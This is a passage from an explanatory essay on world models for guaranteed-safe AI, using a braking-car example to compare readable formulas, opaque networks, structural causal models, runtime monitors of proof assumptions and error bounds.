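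Dividing the proof into layers would reduce how much a person has to read. Suppose a million-line tyre model implies that the car slows by at least 4 m/s² on every road that meets certain conditions, and the proof that the car stops uses nothing else from the model. A person then has to read only that claim and its conditions. The team can test the claim on real roads, and if it is true, errors elsewhere in the model don't affect the car's safety. The large model is essential only for roads where nobody has measured the braking, and someone still has to examine its assumptions about those roads.

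### Readable variables and an opaque function

Another compromise is to choose variables with known meanings and let a network compute how they change, as AIFS does for weather. People can still examine the network's behaviour if it has few inputs. For example, an engineer can plot predicted deceleration against speed and would notice if it rose to 15 m/s², which is implausible for an ordinary car. But no plot can show the whole function if the network has twelve inputs.

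The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people often accept opaque models without gaining accuracy, because simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful variables. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and criminal record, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

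Braking resembles this example because a few physical quantities explain most of it. Camera images do not resemble it, and in weather forecasting the learned models do perform better on many variables. Worden wants the world model to include human society, but he admits that theories of society have vague limits and predict little, so a readable model of society would have to leave much unspecified. Rudin's comparison also concerns average accuracy, whereas a proof depends on the largest error. A formula with slightly worse average accuracy may be the better choice if its largest error is easier to bound.

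### Structured models of cause and effect

Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), researchers at the University of York, argue for more structure than readable variables alone. Zou points out that a car's perception software, simulator, monitor and safety case may each treat uncertainty and operating limits differently. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, the three propose a shared model that people can interpret and machines can verify. It describes the conditions under which a system can operate safely and how those conditions affect one another.

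For the braking car, such a model could represent how fog reduces the distance at which the camera detects an obstacle, and how this distance limits the safe speed. If fog cuts the distance to 30 m and the car brakes at 5 m/s², the car must drive below 17.3 m/s (62 km/h), ignoring any delay before braking. Designers can use this limit as a requirement, testers can check it in simulation, and a monitor can enforce it on the road.

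Sharing one model keeps these activities consistent, but it also spreads any mistake in the model to all of them. Suppose the fog also wets the road and reduces braking to 4 m/s². The safe speed is then 15.5 m/s. If the model doesn't include this effect, the designers, the testers and the monitor will all use 17.3 m/s.

### Checking the model while the system runs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that the relevant parts of a world model should be "auditable or monitorable at run time", which suggests that monitoring could sometimes replace reading the model. ARIA's thesis treats monitoring as an additional layer of defence.

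Comparing predictions with observations also works for black-box models, but the warning can come too late. Gentle braking beforehand is a weak test because, if the controller commands a deceleration of 1 m/s², the car responds in the same way on dry asphalt and on a road that allows at most 3 m/s².

A monitor can instead check the proof's assumptions directly, for example that the road is warmer than 5 °C. On ice, where the car brakes at only 1 m/s², it needs about 140 m to slow from 20 m/s to 11 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop within 60 m. A thermometer can give a warning before the car reaches the ice. In its driving example, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has the monitor switch in advance to a backup system with a smaller specification and a world model that makes weaker assumptions. The backup's proof might assume braking of only 1 m/s².

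This kind of monitor works only if somebody has stated the assumption and a sensor can measure it. A cheap thermometer can check an assumption about temperature, but no sensor can confirm that nobody will step into the road without looking.

### What readability adds to an error bound

Suppose a team has proved that a network's predicted deceleration is within 1 m/s² of the truth on every road in a certain area. If the network predicts 5 m/s², the car decelerates at 4 m/s² or more and stops from 20 m/s within 50 m. As long as the premises of the bound are true, being able to read the network would not make this conclusion more certain. A clear formula with no error bound cannot support a safety proof for the real car.

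Readability helps people question those premises and repair the model when one fails. If the car takes 55 m to stop, an engineer with a formula can check the friction and the slope separately, while the team with the network knows only that the bound was wrong.

A readable model also helps when conditions change. If the owner fits winter tyres, the old bound no longer applies to either model. The engineer can change the friction coefficient in the formula and keep the rest, whereas the team with the network may have to collect new data across the whole area. But the engineer still has to measure how the car brakes on the new tyres, because reading the new coefficient doesn't show whether it is right.
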